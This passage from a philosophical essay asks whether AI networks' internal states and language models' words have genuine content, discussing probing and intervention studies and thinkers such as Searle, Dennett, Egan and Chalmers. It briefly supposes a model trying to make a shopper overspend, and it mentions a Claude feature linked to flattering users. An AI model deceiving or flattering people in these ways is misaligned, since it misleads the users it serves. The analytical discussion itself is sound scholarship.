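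Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built more varied sets of statements and tested interventions. They asked a model whether statements were true or false, moved its activations along a candidate direction for truth, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. They found that the direction could differ between closely related groups of statements, such as positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity.

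When researchers ask a model for the word "True", a state that merely prepares it to say "True" could produce the same result as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a better kind of test with a shopper who wants to save money and can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The researcher pushes the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". If the state works as a belief, the model should now recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one, without being asked whether any statement is true.

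This test assumes the model's advice is honest. A model trying to make the shopper overspend would also need to represent which player costs less. If it represented the prices the wrong way round, it would recommend the $50 player by mistake, and correcting its internal state would make its advice worse for the shopper.

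## Whether the content is real, and whether it is the machine's own

Suppose a model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" passes every test. It carries information about which price is higher, the model uses it, and pushing it towards "false" makes the model recommend the more expensive record player. A sceptic could accept these results but still say that some numbers changed other numbers, and that calling any of them a representation adds nothing. She could also say that if the numbers are about prices, it is only because people treat them that way.

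### What content adds to the causal story

When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and fires the gun. Designers put the pin there to respond reliably to the trigger, but nobody explains how the gun works by saying that the pin represents the trigger. The American philosopher William Ramsey used this example in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) against the idea that a state represents whatever it has the job of responding to. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes Ramsey's alternative, that a representation has to satisfy a "job description". It must play a role that we would recognise as representing, and relaying a cause to an effect isn't enough.

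Ramsey compared two ways to get a toy car round an S-shaped track. One car has rods on its sides that turn the wheels when the rods touch a wall. The other steers by a groove inside it that has the same shape as the track. The rods are relays, like the firing pin. The groove works as a map, because the car gets round only if the groove's shape matches the track's.

By this standard, the refill network's score looks like a relay between the camera and the pump. An engineer could test this by covering the camera for an hour. If the score kept falling as the fuel ran down, and the pump came on at about the right time, the score would be standing in for the tank without input from the camera. The toy network can't do this, because it computes each score only from the current photograph. The Othello model is a better candidate, since it isn't given the board as input and uses its states for the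 squares to compute which moves are legal.

Frances Egan gives content a more modest role. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argued that a computational theory describes the mathematical function a device computes, and that saying what its states are about in the world is a *gloss* that connects the mathematics with whatever the theorist set out to explain. In the refill network, the score is a weighted sum of the units' values, which would be the same in a device that monitored an oven. Someone who wants to know why the tank never runs dry may say that the score represents the fuel level. Someone who studies how the network processes photographs may say that it represents the height of a dark band in the image. On Egan's view, both glosses can be appropriate. An experiment could show that the network computes some other function, but not that only one gloss is true.

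Richmond also asks how talk of representation helps scientists, and leaves aside what representation is. If you found a computer on a beach, you would probably describe its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and some of its circuits as AND-gates. This would let you use the structure of logic as a model of the machine's causes and effects. The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers similarly describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, in terms of irregularities in the Moon's motion. Richmond thinks this description helps them whether or not the device really represents the Moon.

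Daniel Dennett located content in patterns of behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains his view that we can best predict some systems by adopting the *intentional stance*, which means treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description predicted the program's play, although no line of its code corresponded to that belief. So failing to find a vehicle with this content in the program would not refute the description.

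In *Real Patterns* (1991) Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a full list of the data. Suppose a log records whether the refill pump was on or off at 1,000 moments, with equal numbers of each. Copying the log takes 1,000 bits. If we already know the fuel level at each moment, the rule "on when the tank is low" might reproduce the log with 20 exceptions. Naming each exception takes about 10 bits, so the rule and its exceptions together take only a little more than 200 bits.

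This rule mentions only the tank and the pump, so it doesn't yet give us a reason to talk about content. But suppose all 20 exceptions occurred when sunlight on the glass made an empty tank look full. The rule "the pump comes on when the network takes the tank to be low" could then cover those cases too, and predict what will happen on the next sunny day.

The prediction has to succeed, because people adopt the intentional stance very easily. Freire and colleagues describe an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. A user's impression that a chatbot wants something is similarly weak evidence that it does.

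Shea's view that content explains success and failure doesn't depend on anyone making predictions. The score still matches the fuel level when nobody is watching. A complete account of the electronics would explain every time the pump switched on, but it could easily leave out what this network shares with another that does the same job with different numbers. Chalmers (2025) makes a similar point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He grants that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better, but thinks that a description in terms of goals and models of the world can give reasons and generalisations that the algorithmic description leaves out.

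Shea seems right that the match between score and fuel is as real as the electronics. But Egan could accept this and point out that the score also matches the fuel's weight and the height of the dark band. Her view is most plausible where several descriptions explain the same successes equally well, and less plausible where they differ on what counts as a failure. On the sunny day, for example, the score may match the dark band perfectly, and it is wrong only when described in terms of fuel.

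### Original and derived content

A shopping list is about butter because the shopper uses it that way. Her wish for butter doesn't seem to need anyone to read it in order to be about butter. Philosophers call the list's aboutness *derived*, because it depends on users or designers, and the wish's *original*. John Searle argued that computers have only the derived kind.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes listed as the response, and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would think a native speaker had written. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules about the shapes of symbols, or *syntax*, isn't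 enough to give them meaning, or *semantics*.

Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the cameras would only send in more symbols.

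In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates that a table with one reply for each possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, whereas the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The rulebook in Searle's Chinese room must therefore contain procedures that work for questions its author never considered, rather than just a list of replies. Choi argues that the right arrangement of such procedures is sufficient for meaning wherever we can specify what counts as a correct answer. But Searle could still ask who specifies what is correct, since a procedure for adding numerals gives right answers only if the marks stand for numbers.

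Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies Searle's distinction to language models. Keshet says that a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning, not mistaken, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to her. Keshet holds that a language model is like the thermometer, since it learns statistical relations between tokens and has no access to what they stand for.

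It is hard to say what evidence could change this verdict. Searle thought brains produce original intentionality through their biological powers, and that a machine would need equivalent powers. On his view, running the right program could never show that a machine had those powers. Probes and interventions reveal how a network processes its states, so for Searle they can't show that the content is the network's own.

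Dennett replied that human content has the same kind of origin as a machine's. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he imagined an American vending machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into that state, we say it has made an error. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where its new owners use it because it accepts a local coin, the quarter-balboa. Now the machine makes an error if an American quarter puts it into that state. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and only what people use it for could settle what its state means.

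Dennett then asked the reader to imagine wanting to survive until the twenty-fifth century. You freeze your body and build a robot to protect it for four hundred years. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans you could not have foreseen. On Searle's view, its states still have only the aboutness you gave them. But biologists describe our bodies as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because they come from yours, then our purposes are also derived, because they come from natural selection.

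A follower of Searle can reply that the shopper's list gets its content from her mind, but natural selection has no mind from which our ancestors' brains could have got their content. This is a good answer to the claim that human content is derived in the same way as the list's. It also shows that we should distinguish dependence on somebody's interpretation from dependence on a history.

Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd their flocks, but what a dog sees when it looks at a sheep doesn't depend on how shepherds interpret its brain. Similarly, engineers chose a trained network's training, but its content may not depend on how they interpret it. Repainting a fuel gauge's dial changes what the needle means, because drivers use the gauge by reading it. But if engineers agreed to read a high score in the refill network as "empty", the pump would still respond as if the tank were full. The score's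 role inside the network limits what people can make it mean by agreement. An intervention on the network can therefore provide evidence against the view that content is purely a matter of interpretation. That evidence wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks original content must also mean something *to* the system.

### Whether original content requires consciousness

Some philosophers explain "meaning something to the system" through consciousness. In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), Uriah Kriegel argued that only conscious experiences have original content. Unconscious states can have content, but only because an ideal interpreter would assign it to them, and the interpreter's own content comes from conscious experience. Angela Mendelovici defended a related view in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). She accepts that unconscious states can track things and guide behaviour,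 but denies that this is enough to make them about those things.

This approach fits perception well. It is hard to describe what it is like to see a red tomato without saying that something looks red and round. The approach also avoids having to choose among a state's many causes and functions, because the experience itself presents one thing rather than another.

Thoughts are a harder case because thinking about inflation may feel no different from thinking about unemployment, apart from the words in one's head, yet the two thoughts plainly differ in content. Scientists also explain much of vision through processes that people aren't conscious of. Kriegel can say that the content of these processes is derived, but the explanations seem to work whether or not anyone interprets the brain.

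If Kriegel and Mendelovici are right, a network could pass the tests for information, use and misrepresentation and still have no original content. Showing that it had original content would require evidence that it was conscious. On Kriegel's view, a researcher could still say that an unconscious network's score represents fuel, but she would have to add that the score's content is derived.

### Whether a language model's words mean anything

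A model's printed words and its internal states are different things, and one could have meaning without the other:

| | Output means something in a language | Output means nothing in a language |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal states have content** | A person talking | A warehouse robot driving to a shelf |
| **Internal states have no content** | A photocopier copying a novel | Wind blowing sand into the shape of a sentence |

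Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words belong in the right-hand column. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean the equipment. Still, most people would judge that what Sita said was false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. She didn't have to reflect on that intention. On their account, it is enough that a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she spoke.

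To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model turns text into numbered tokens, and claim that it gives "bat" the same vector whatever the word means. This is true only of the initial vector. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains, a modern model's attention heads then mix in information from the surrounding words, so later vectors for an ambiguous word depend on its context. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, a later state that corresponded to the animal and explained why the model wrote "bat" would be a candidate for an implicit intention. A researcher could replace that state with the one for the sports equipment and see whether the model then wrote about cricket instead of caves.

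They also argue that the same kind of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network shows that its vectors encode language. But nothing in a nerve cell shows whether its signals began in an eye or an ear, and people can still understand what they read.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn so much from a model's outputs, even if the outputs are meaningless, because readers supply an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the model answers that a bat can, you assume that "bat" means the animal, because otherwise the answer would be useless to you.

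Externalists about meaning think that the history of words can explain much of what this account explains by intentions. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong, but his word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history.

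Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and whether using a word requires at least a minimal intention to use it as others do. They ask only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the thin intention is necessary. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. The history of the sound is the same in both uses, so something about the speaker must make the difference. They add that a general intention to speak as others do wouldn't determine which of the two kinds of bat a speaker means.

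Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), do not appeal to intentions at all. They think philosophers have built theories of meaning around human psychology and should not assume that every part of them applies to machines. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report their proposal, a system can refer to the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if most of a model's information about the name "Muhammad" came from the famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. This is a problem if the model stores its information about everyone with that name together. Cappelen and Dever have a reply if the model separates them by context, though they would need to explain how a person who appears only in a prompt can be the source.

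Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Ruth Millikan's account of language to language models. Millikan holds that words, like hearts, have functions because of their history. People keep using a word because it has an effect that benefits both speakers and hearers, and that effect is its function. A particular use can have this function whatever is in the speaker's mind. Grindrod argues that a language model's words share this history, since the model produces them as a result of learning where and why people used them before. Sand that happens to form a word has no such connection with earlier uses.

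Grindrod excludes very simple models, such as one that picks each word using only the word before it, because they don't capture enough about why people use words. The exact cutoff is unclear. A parrot that learned "hello" from its owner also says it because people have found the word useful, and Grindrod's explanation would have to exclude the parrot too.

If this argument is right, a model's words could be meaningful even if none of its internal states had content. Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a model the kind of function that mental content requires. Similarly, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise concerns words, whose meaning depends on convention. A frog's visual states don't depend on convention, so they can represent a fly without the frog intending to communicate. Even if the Othello model's printed moves meant nothing, its internal state for a square could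 still be wrong about whose disc was there.

### Content without belief or a mind

A network can have states with content without having beliefs. Chalmers proposes that *propositional attitudes*, such as beliefs and desires, belong to a broader class of *generalized* attitudes that don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This description helps explain what the thermostat does, whether or not it believes or wants anything.

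Even a generalized attitude requires more than a list of active concepts. Chalmers points out that the concepts for "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A whole proposition isn't enough either, since the warehouse robot's two registers held the same proposition in different roles.

Researchers have made some progress on finding propositions. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to pick out names and countries in a model's activations and another probe to detect which name went with which country. Together the probes could recover facts stated in a short text, such as that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance, and it doesn't show which attitude the model takes to each proposition.

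A label for a unit can also hide the difference between having a property and representing it. Chalmers discusses a unit that Anthropic's researchers found in a Claude model, which is active when the model flatters people. The unit might represent flattery, or help to produce it without representing it, just as a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. One test would be to give the model a story about a flatterer and ask for a blunt summary. If the story activates the unit while the model flatters nobody, that supports the view that the unit represents flattery.

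Chalmers also describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, an effect we would expect a belief to have. But researchers later found that the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. A person who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally name it. The change affected more than one answer, but it fell short of an ordinary human belief.

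Whether such states are genuine beliefs is a further question. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which one deserves the name will be partly verbal. He doesn't think this about consciousness. He suggests that researchers could one day log an AI system's goals and judgements by combining facts about its algorithm and surroundings with a theory of content. To log its conscious states, they would also need a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness. If Kriegel or Mendelovici is right, they would need that theory before they could say that any of the content in the log of goals and judgements was original.
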